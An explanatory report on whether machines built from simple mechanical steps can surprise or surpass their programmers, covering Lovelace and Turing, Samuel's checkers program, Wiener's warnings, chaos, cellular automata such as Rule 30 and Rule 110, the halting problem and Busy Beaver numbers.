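# Can simple mechanical steps produce unpredictable and superhuman behaviour?

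## What does it mean to say that a machine only takes simple steps?

A digital computer carries out enormous numbers of very simple operations, such as comparing two digits or copying a digit from one place to another. Each operation follows a fixed rule, and none requires understanding what the result is for. Programs made up entirely of these operations now play chess and Go better than any person, hold conversations and prove new mathematical theorems. Since Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, people have argued about how much such a machine can do and whether the simplicity of its operations limits it.

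Some conclude that it must. Their reasoning, which rarely appears in full, comes to this:

1. Every step that a computer takes is simple and mechanical.
2. Anyone who knows the steps can foresee the result.
3. Therefore a computer can neither surprise the people who know its rules nor surpass them.

Ada Lovelace raised the best-known early objection of this kind in 1843, when she wrote about Babbage's machine. Engineers would readily accept the premise about simple steps. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about foresight, that anyone who knows the machine's rules can foresee what it will do. If that is true, the machine cannot surprise anyone who knows its rules. It cannot surpass them either, because a person who foresees every move of a chess program can play those moves herself. If the premise is false, neither conclusion follows.

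### The terms of the argument

Logicians use "mechanical" as a technical term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four conditions for a mechanical method: it has a finite number of exact instructions; it produces its result in a finite number of steps; a person could, in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil; and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four. An algorithm is a mechanical method, and a mechanical step is one operation in it, fixed by a rule that someone could follow without judgement or understanding.

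The paper-and-pencil condition makes the premise about foresight true almost by definition, because a person who could in principle work through every step by hand could, with enough of a head start, reach the machine's result first. But this assumes unlimited time and patience. The conclusion is about actual people, such as a programmer playing against her own chess program, and for them the premise has to hold within a lifetime, and usually within minutes.

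In this report, a result is unpredictable to an observer if they cannot foresee it before the process has run, given their knowledge and computing power. The product of two four-digit numbers is unpredictable to most people if they have one second and no paper, but predictable if they have time and a pencil. A process is deterministic if the same starting state always leads to the same result, so a deterministic process can still be unpredictable. Multiplication, for example, is deterministic even when nobody can do it in their head. Many programs, including chatbots, draw random numbers as they run, but they too are deterministic if those numbers are counted as part of the starting state.

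Likewise, "superhuman" means better than the best people at a particular task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication and at nothing else, so the conclusion is false in its unrestricted form, and anyone defending it has to say which tasks they mean. Superintelligence is a much stronger idea. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it as AI that beats the best humans at every mental task.

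### Four things that can be complex

Whether a computer is a simple machine depends on what one measures, because each step may be simple while the program is huge. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a clear example. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) puts their size at between ten billion and a trillion weights, which are the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes.

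| What may be complex | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The single step | Size of the rule for one operation | Comparing two binary digits: four possible cases |
| The program with its stored data | Length of everything in storage at the start | A language model with a trillion weights |
| The run | Number of steps before the result | One second of work by a processor that takes three billion steps a second: about 95 years for a person at one step a second, without sleep |
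| The output | Length of the shortest full description of it | A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1: long, but one sentence describes them |

The simplicity of a machine's steps, the length of its program, its running time and the complexity of its output vary more or less independently. A program that counts to a trillion is short and runs for a long time, but its output is dull. A program that prints a stored novel produces intricate output after a very short run, but only because the novel was in storage from the start. Some short programs with trivial steps produce output that nobody can foresee without running them. The argument from simple steps assumes, without giving a reason, that everything else about the machine must be simple too.

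### Computation from trivial parts

Every digital computation is made up of simple steps. The circuits in a computer consist of gates, small groups of transistors that take in binary digits and output a single binary digit. A NAND gate (short for "not and") has two inputs. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

A different gate, XOR or "exclusive or", puts out 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Four NAND gates are enough to build it. With inputs a and b, connect them like this:

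- n = NAND(a, b)
- p = NAND(a, n)
- q = NAND(b, n)
- result = NAND(p, q)

| a | b | n | p | q | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These gates compute XOR only in combination. XOR gives the last digit of the sum of two binary digits (1 + 1 is 10, which ends in 0), and one more gate, NAND(n, n), gives the digit to carry, so five gates can add two binary digits. Nine gates can also add a carry from the previous column, and a row of 64 such groups can add any two numbers up to about 18 quintillion.

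The same approach works for any rule that turns a fixed number of binary digits into a single digit. An engineer can list every possible input, use NOT and AND to build a small circuit that recognises each input for which the answer is 1, and join these circuits with OR. One NAND gate makes a NOT, two make an AND and three make an OR. Engineers can also make memory from NAND gates by feeding outputs back into inputs. Together with a clock to set the pace, these logic and memory circuits make a computer.

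Before electronic computers existed, Alan Turing analysed how a human clerk calculates on squared paper. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) splits the clerk's work into operations "so elementary that it is not easy to imagine them further divided". A Turing machine does this work with a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal conditions, or states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example has four lines: write 0 and move right; move right; write 1 and move right; move right and start again. It prints 0 and 1 in turn on alternate squares, forever.

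Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of letters or as a single number. The number for the machine that alternates 0 and 1 has 47 digits. He also gave the full table of one fixed machine that can read such a string from its tape and imitate, step by step, whatever machine the string describes. This machine is universal, meaning that, given suitable input, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A laptop is also universal, apart from its finite memory, which is why it can switch from a spreadsheet to a chess program without any change to its circuits.

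### How small a universal machine can be

A universal machine can have a simple mechanism. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) trace the search for the smallest one back to a question posed in 1956 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Marvin Minsky and Watanabe competed to find it in the early 1960s, and in 1962 Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 lines.

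The most famous result came in 2007. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old engineering student in Birmingham, proved that a machine with two states and three symbols is universal, and won a prize from Stephen Wolfram's software company, as Scientific American's *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000* reported. The machine has six rules. According to Wolfram Science's *Technical Commentary*, Smith built a chain of rule systems, each able to imitate the next, from the small machine to cyclic tag systems. Researchers already knew that cyclic tag systems, a family of simple procedures for rewriting strings of symbols, were universal. The chain covered computations of any finite length, and a further construction covered unbounded computations. The proof appeared in a journal in 2020, as *Universality of Wolfram’s 2, 3 Turing Machine*.

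Whether this is the smallest universal machine depends on the definition. Wolfram, in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved*, acknowledges that early definitions required a universal machine to halt and allowed only a finite amount of writing on the initial tape. Smith's machine never halts and needs a specially prepared tape. Neary and Woods mention a claim by Pavlotskaya, without a published proof, that no machine of that size is universal if it must have a halting rule. Smith's result and Pavlotskaya's claim could both be right, since they concern different definitions.

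Smith's machine is also useless in practice. He told Scientific American that programming it to work out 2 + 2 would take more memory than any known computer has. Scott Aaronson and Martin Davis, two experts the magazine consulted, doubted that the result mattered much, and for computer science at large that seems fair. The argument about simple steps doesn't need it either, since Minsky's machine is universal by the ordinary definition and its rules fit on a page. Neary and Woods also proved that the smallest known universal machines don't need exponentially more time than the machines they imitate, as had seemed to be the case for decades. Some of their own tiny machines can reproduce a run of t steps in a time that grows no faster than t⁶. That is still very slow for a long run, but it doesn't limit what the machine can compute.

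All programs run as simple steps. A program that loses at noughts and crosses and one that beats the world chess champion can run on the same chip, through the same gates. If simple steps limited skill, the limit would be the same for both programs, and at least as high as the skill of the best program anyone has ever run. So what holds a particular program back must be its instructions and stored data, or the time and memory it has.

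Universality doesn't guarantee that a program exists for a given task, that anyone could find one, or that it would finish in a reasonable time. Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can perform certain well-defined tasks. But large and elaborate computers can't perform them either, so the simplicity of the steps isn't the obstacle.

### "AI is just math"

People most often make this argument in public with a single phrase. At the American Museum of Natural History debate in March 2026, the Columbia statistician Cynthia Rush said of systems like ChatGPT that "it's still math at the bottom", and that this made it hard for her to imagine them becoming very dangerous, at least in the short term. The host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, summed up her point by saying that at the base level of the human mind there are just neurons firing, a comparison that counts against her argument.

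Tyson's comparison exposes a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming without a reason that the whole has a property of its parts. *Aren’t AIs “just math”?*, a page on the website of Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a digital picture of flowers, which a computer stores as 1s and 0s, though nobody infers that the picture must be about numbers. Millière and Buckner call the version that critics apply to language models the "Redescription Fallacy" and compare it to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers hitting strings.

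Some inferences from parts to whole are valid, though. If each step of a program is deterministic, so is the entire run. A chess bishop stays on squares of one colour at every move, so no sequence of moves can take it to the other colour. A defender of "just math" needs a property like the bishop's square colour, one that every step preserves and that the feat in question would have to change. Millière and Buckner similarly hold that the argument is valid only if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently unable to do the thing at issue, but people who say "just math" seldom offer such evidence.

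The reasons they have offered have a poor record. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes the philosopher Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why certain neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild contrasts this with networks that beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. He argues that a very simple mechanism, the gradual correction of errors, turned out to be extraordinarily powerful at scale. He adds that this mechanism is only one component, and that the successes also depended on how engineers organised the networks around it. The four NAND gates are a much smaller example of how the arrangement of simple parts affects what they can do together.

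The phrase is also a poor guide to what a system will do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that "it's just doing matrix multiplication", a description of the arithmetic inside a language model, applies equally well to a correct proof and a blunder, so nobody can use it to predict which the model will produce. The paper is about whether language models have mental states such as beliefs, and a reply to "just math" doesn't settle that. But the point does bear on the premise about foresight, because knowing what kind of steps a machine takes helps very little in predicting the result.

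The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* calls "AI is just linear algebra" a deepity, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a remark that is trivially true on one reading and, on another, false but would be momentous if true. The true reading is that a computer does nothing beyond the steps, even when a program gets good at something. Anyone with a complete record of the run could check that each operation was carried out correctly. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this too, and adds that people do not yet understand how the steps in a modern AI system produce its behaviour. Rush said something similar later in the same debate. Researchers can write down the equation for such a system, she said, but it would fill a mile-high stack of paper, and the hard part is explaining the system's reasoning in terms a person can follow.

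## Can a machine surprise the person who programmed it?

Lovelace's objection appeared in her translator's notes. In 1842 Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published an article in French about Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, which would take its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace translated the article into English the following year and added notes longer than the article itself. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* explains that these notes are the most complete account of the machine's advanced powers, because nobody ever built the full machine.

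In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace opens the last note, Note G, by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth, and its job is to make available what people already know.

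In her notes on the Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace assumes that the people who give the engine its orders often can't foresee the results. The engine could evaluate a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew which operations to perform. For the Moon's motion, calculations by different astronomers agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 numbers, and she expected the engine to remove the errors in calculation. She also saw that a few instructions could direct a long run. To eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations, the engine would repeat a group of three operations 330 times, and three cards would be enough to order all of them.

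Some of Lovelace's suggestions sound close to origination. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. People could also make up arbitrary mathematical laws, run them on the engine and get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement.

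In the popular version of Lovelace's remark, a machine can do *only* what people know how to order it to do. Alan Turing pointed out in a footnote that her sentence lacks the word "only". Without it, the sentence describes what the engine can do but sets no upper limit. Lovelace set that limit in the surrounding sentences, where she denied that the engine can originate or anticipate anything. So her objection was about originality, and later readers added the idea that a programmer can foresee everything a machine does.

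### Turing's reply

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but that her remark didn't rule out building one. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did think for itself.

He then considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed a teacher planted. The second, which he thought was better, is that a machine can never "take us by surprise".

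Turing first answered that machines surprised him very often. He would hastily calculate what a machine was going to do, assuming, say, that the voltage at two points was the same, and he was often wrong. This alone proves little, because a more careful engineer would have got the voltages right. Turing expected critics to say that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine. He rightly replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine, but a broken machine can surprise people too.

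His argument about consequences is much stronger. Turing wrote that people who think machines can't surprise anyone are assuming that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. This is false even in simple cases. A schoolchild who knows what a prime number is knows enough to work out whether 1,000,001 is prime, but still doesn't know the answer. (It isn't, because it equals 101 × 9,901.) The premise about foresight rests on the same mistake, that knowing the steps means knowing where they lead. Turing added that people who forget this come to see no value in working out consequences, which is most of what computers do.

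The argument shows that foresight isn't automatic, but it leaves open how much work it takes. A patient person might always be able to work out what the machine will do. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict its response to a new number. But his challenge was to people who could see only the inputs and outputs. Anyone with the text of the program could have worked out each reply by hand, so the example doesn't refute a premise about people who know the rules. If Turing was right, it shows that people can fail to work out even a very short program from its behaviour.

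Turing's last argument was about machines that learn. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which might be fairly simple, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The machine's basic rules would never change, and they would fully determine how it reacted to any experience. Education would change only a lower level of rules, much as ordinary laws change under the US Constitution. The machine's teacher, Turing wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

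A programmer may therefore know every basic rule of a machine and still fail to predict what it will do, while a teacher who knows little about the mechanism may predict its behaviour fairly well, as dog owners do with their dogs. In 1950 this was mostly speculation. Turing had taught one small machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

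### Samuel's checkers program

Better evidence came from Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, who had a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) by 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that exploring every possible line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. At three choices every billionth of a second, that would take 10²¹ centuries. The program had to make do with looking a few moves ahead and estimating who stood better. It chose a move like this:

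1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on, to a depth of at least three moves. It looked further ahead when a capture was possible, up to a limit of twenty.
2. It gave a score to each position at the end of these lines.
3. It worked backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, a procedure known as minimax. It then played the move with the best resulting score.

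The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as control of the centre of the board. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and whether it is good or bad. Samuel set the value of the pieces himself, with two kings worth three ordinary men. He didn't know the right weights for the other features, or even which ones should be positive, so he had the program find them.

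The program learned by comparing, after each move, the score it had given the position one move earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. If the new score was lower, the reverse applied. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with the direction of these errors, and set the weights from that record. It used 16 of its 38 features at a time. When a feature had the weakest record too often, it moved to the bottom of the reserve list and the feature at the top replaced it.

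The program could practise by playing both sides. One player, Alpha, adjusted its scoring weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck on a poor set.

Over the first series of 28 games, the program improved erratically from playing extremely badly to playing like "a better-than-average player". Samuel then made the learning more stable and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, the program's learning had shown that many of the features had started with the wrong sign, so that they counted against a player when they should have counted in the player's favour, or vice versa. Samuel reported that in eight to ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program.

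He had done most of the detailed work himself, so few people have ever known a program's rules better, but he could not have followed them by hand during a game. By his timings, the IBM 704 computer took about 7.5 thousandths of a second to score a position using sixteen features, so it could score at most 4,000 positions in the 30 seconds it usually had for a move. A person who took one minute over each position would need nearly three days, without sleep, to work out a single move. The premise about foresight is therefore false for a real programmer playing against the program.

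Samuel supplied much of the program's knowledge of checkers. He drew up the list of features himself and found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and he found some useful features more or less by accident that had little to do with normal checkers lore. After 28 games, the program played well in the middle of the game but couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one.

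### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and the game became famous as a computer's victory over a master. IBM had described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program, Chinook, was far stronger. Schaeffer found that Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966 and had apparently made his name by beating local players.

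According to Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved his last guard off the back row and gave the program a free king. Nine moves later the program made a terrible move that would have let Nealey draw. Nealey missed the chance and said afterwards that the machine had played the ending perfectly. Samuel, who had written the program, mistook its blunder for a masterstroke in his notes on the game.

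Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight, as the University of Alberta page also records. A year later, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program had improved greatly but still couldn't outplay masters. So it was never superhuman at checkers, and the first Nealey game is poor evidence that it was even very good. But the argument from simple steps is that a machine can't surpass anyone who knows its rules, and the program only had to outplay Samuel to refute that.

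### Wiener and Samuel disagree

Samuel didn't draw this conclusion. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article about machines that learn, in the journal Science. Wiener argued that even if machines don't surpass human intelligence, they can and often do surpass people at particular tasks. People may not understand how a machine is doing a task until long after it has finished, so although they can in theory criticise what it does, their criticism may come too late to prevent a disaster.

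Samuel replied in Science that September with an article subtitled "A Refutation". He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that someone hasn't put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are either the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down.

Whether Samuel was right depends on what "put in" means. He put in the learning procedure and the list of features, and together with the games played, these determined the final weights. In that sense the weights were there from the start. But he didn't know what they were and needed the machine to find out. If "put in" means that the programmer already has the knowledge or skill that comes out, his own program is a counterexample to his claim.

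Samuel's argument about goals was stronger. He had noted in 1959 that if he reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would try to lose its pieces and would get better at it with practice. It could find ways of playing that he didn't know, but he had decided what counted as playing well. However, a machine that pursues its programmer's goal quickly, by means that nobody has understood, is enough to cause the problem Wiener warned about, even if it doesn't choose its own goals.

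Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed, unlike some of the later ones. He feared that recent developments would have made Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" much worse. In the same comments, he said that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to need people.

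### Surprise and originality

Lovelace wrote about originating things and never mentioned surprise. Sylvie Delacroix, a scholar of law and ethics, argues that Turing answered a different objection from Lovelace's. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend can prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows how good she is.

Delacroix also distinguishes trivial surprises from deeper ones. A trivial surprise happens because people can store and process only so much information, as when Turing guessed wrong about a voltage. A deeper surprise makes people rethink how they understand themselves or the world. Her example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that led experts to question strategies they had long taken for granted. Even then, she says, the program didn't originate anything. It picked one of many legal moves, and the experts supplied the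 new understanding by recognising what the move meant.

Turing had defended the link between surprise and originality in a 1951 BBC broadcast. He said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it. The word "interesting" matters because it excludes faults and random noise, but he didn't dwell on what makes something interesting.

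Delacroix's criticism weakens Turing's story about the voltages but doesn't affect his argument about consequences. If someone who knows the rules can't foresee the result, the premise about foresight is false, however dull the result is. The fact that AlphaGo's move was one of the legal ones also isn't a good reason to deny the program credit, since the same is true of every move a human master has played.

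Her better reason is that originality takes an effort to interpret the expectations people share, so as to challenge them and still be understood. In 2021, before ChatGPT, she held that no machine could do this. If she is right about what originality requires, Turing's surprises don't show that a machine is original. But her argument is based on what particular machines lack, and gives no reason to think that a system made of simple steps could never be original.

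Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci took another approach in 2001, with what they called the Lovelace Test. A program passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
- It can do so repeatedly, so the output isn't the result of a hardware fault.
- Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output.

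This test requires more than surprise, because a designer may fail to predict an output and still be able to explain it afterwards. Samuel could have listed every position, score and weight that led to a winning move, but it is much less clear whether he could have said why those weights suited checkers. The test doesn't specify which kind of explanation counts. If tracing every step is enough, no program will ever pass, because a designer with a full record of the run can explain any output. If the explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, a payroll program might pass just because its code is badly written.

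The result also depends on who does the explaining. An unchanged program could pass on Monday and fail on Friday because its designer spent the week studying it. That would be fine in a test of unpredictability, which is always relative to an observer, but it is a serious problem for a test of originality if originality is supposed to be a property of the machine.

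## How can a rule be fully known and its result still be unforeseeable?

Samuel couldn't foresee his program's moves because it scored thousands of positions in the time he could consider one. The amount of computation required is one of three obstacles to predicting a deterministic process. The observer may also not know the starting state precisely enough, or there may be no general method for answering the question. More time or a faster computer helps with only some of these obstacles.

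### Errors that double

The logistic map is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Anyone can run it on a pocket calculator.

Starting from 0.301 instead gives 0.8416, 0.5332 and 0.9956 as the first three values, which are still close to those from the first run. But after eight steps the first run has reached 0.448 and the second 0.719.

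To see why, write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle between 0 and a quarter turn. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step just doubles the angle. It also doubles any error in the angle. If the starting value of 0.3 is off by 10⁻¹⁵, the error grows like this:

| Steps | Error in the angle (radians) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
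| 40 | 0.0012 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

A quarter turn, about 1.57 radians, takes x from 0 to 1, so by step 50 the error covers most of that range and the forecast is little better than a guess.

This sensitivity to the starting point is the central feature of chaos. Each extra decimal digit in the starting value adds only three or four steps to the forecast, so forecasting 1,000 steps takes about 300 digits, and nobody can measure a physical quantity that precisely. Gas molecules are even harder to predict, because an office contains about 10²⁵ of them and, according to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

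However, anyone who knows θ exactly can calculate the thousandth value directly by multiplying θ by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and squaring the sine of the result. So chaos is weaker evidence against the premise about foresight than it may seem. A programmer can usually know a program's starting state exactly, and then there is no error to grow. Chaos matters more for machines that rely on measurements, such as robots, and for programs that round their numbers. Ordinary software keeps about 16 significant digits, so when it runs the logistic map from 0.3, its results soon bear no relation to the true values. Two computers that round in the same way will still produce the same incorrect results.

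### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose starting states can be known exactly. In every round, one fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The simplest kind, called elementary, has a single row of cells that are either white (0) or black (1), and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of the two cells beside it. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules.

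Stephen Wolfram, whose company gave the prize for the smallest universal Turing machine, numbered these rules and studied them in the 1980s. His favourite is Rule 30:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. Starting from one black cell, the first eight rows look like this:

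```
.......#.......
......###......
.....##..#.....
....##.####....
...##..#...#...
..##.####.###..
.##..#....#..#.
##.####..######
```

The left side stays fairly regular as the pattern grows, but much of the rest looks random. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it doesn't become periodic within the first billion steps, and that 500,025,038 of those billion cells are black. He ran many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried, without success, to find a neural network that could compute it with less work. For years his company's software used a version of Rule 30 to generate random numbers.

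Anyone can find the nth cell of the column by running the rule, which takes roughly n² cell updates. The millionth cell takes about a trillion updates, which would take a person doing one a second tens of thousands of years. The question is whether there is a quicker way.

Some rules have a shortcut that gives a cell's colour without running the rule. Rule 150 is similar to Rule 30, with XOR in place of OR, so the new cell is left XOR centre XOR right. The colour of the cell just beside the centre in row n, counting the starting row as the first, depends on how many zeros n ends with in binary. The cell is black if that count is odd and white if it is even. A million is a twenty-digit binary number ending in six zeros, so the cell in the millionth row is white.

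Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but he has no proof. Such a proof is very hard to find because it has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column:

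1. Does it ever become periodic?
2. Are black and white cells equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work at least proportional to n?

The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but it is a fairly weak test. The answer could still be "yes" if there were a much faster method that took n steps instead of n².

AI systems settled many open mathematical problems in the second half of 2026, but the Rule 30 problems appear to be still open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (September 2026) describes new ways of representing Rule 30. By its own account, these don't answer the prize questions, but the paper does rule out some simple shortcuts. A machine with only four internal states can carry out the recipe for Rule 150 by reading the binary digits of n from the right. A machine of that type for Rule 30's centre column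 would need at least 8,191 states, and may not exist.

Mathematicians have made more progress on the first question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that Rule 30 can also be run sideways, because the left cell equals the new cell XOR (centre OR right). Two neighbouring columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both were periodic, the whole left side would be too, which is impossible because the starting row has only one black cell.

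Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever settles on a single colour if the starting row has at least one black cell and only finitely many. A column that stayed white or black forever would require infinitely many black cells to its left. But after four decades of work on a rule with only eight cases, no one has proved that the column can't settle into alternating between black and white, or into some longer cycle, so the first prize problem is open too.

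### What is proved about Rule 110

Mathematicians know much more about Rule 110, another elementary rule, than about Rule 30. Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1, as Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*. Cook had earlier proved that Rule 110 is universal, using the starting row to encode the Turing machine it imitates. The proof relies on small structures that travel along the row and collide. Rule 30 has no obvious structures of this kind. Wolfram expects it to be universal too, but nobody has proved it.

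Universality alone doesn't show that prediction is slow. As Wolfram points out, it only means that a suitable starting row exists for each computation. It leaves open what happens from any particular start and how long a computation takes. Neary and Woods answered part of this by proving that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if a very fast parallel method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that every problem in P has such a method. If they are right, even an enormous number of processors can't predict Rule 110 drastically faster than running it.

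This is the best result of its kind for an elementary rule, but it doesn't prove irreducibility. It depends on a widely held but unproved belief, and it concerns the hardest starting rows, not typical ones. It also doesn't rule out a single processor finding the answer with much less work than running the rule, as long as the saving isn't too extreme.

### The halting problem

Anyone with enough time can work out the state of Rule 30 or Rule 110 after any given number of steps. Questions about what happens eventually can be harder. The best known is whether a given program will ever stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer it (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

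The usual proof is short. Suppose someone has a program H that takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always reports correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D:

1. D takes the text of a program P.
2. It runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input.
3. If H reports that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, D stops.

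Now suppose D runs on its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H reports that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but any particular program might still be settled some other way, and programmers often prove that their programs stop. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs for long enough without stopping or receiving new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, then, someone could always settle the question by waiting for the program to stop or repeat a state. But a memory of just 300 binary digits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the wait could be hopelessly long.

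Wolfram raises a similar question about automata in *A New Kind of Science* when he asks whether a pattern will die out, start repeating or grow forever. In one of his examples, the answer is clear after 36 steps. But in general, someone who has watched a pattern grow for a million steps can't tell whether it will stop on the next one.

### Busy Beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a competition. Every Turing machine with n states and two symbols starts on a blank tape. Some run forever. Of those that stop, the one that takes the most steps wins, and S(n) is its number of steps.

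S(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, anyone could decide whether such a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. But this version of the halting problem is undecidable. People can still find individual values, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

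In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called bbchallenge, made up mostly of people with no academic affiliation, proved it in 2024.

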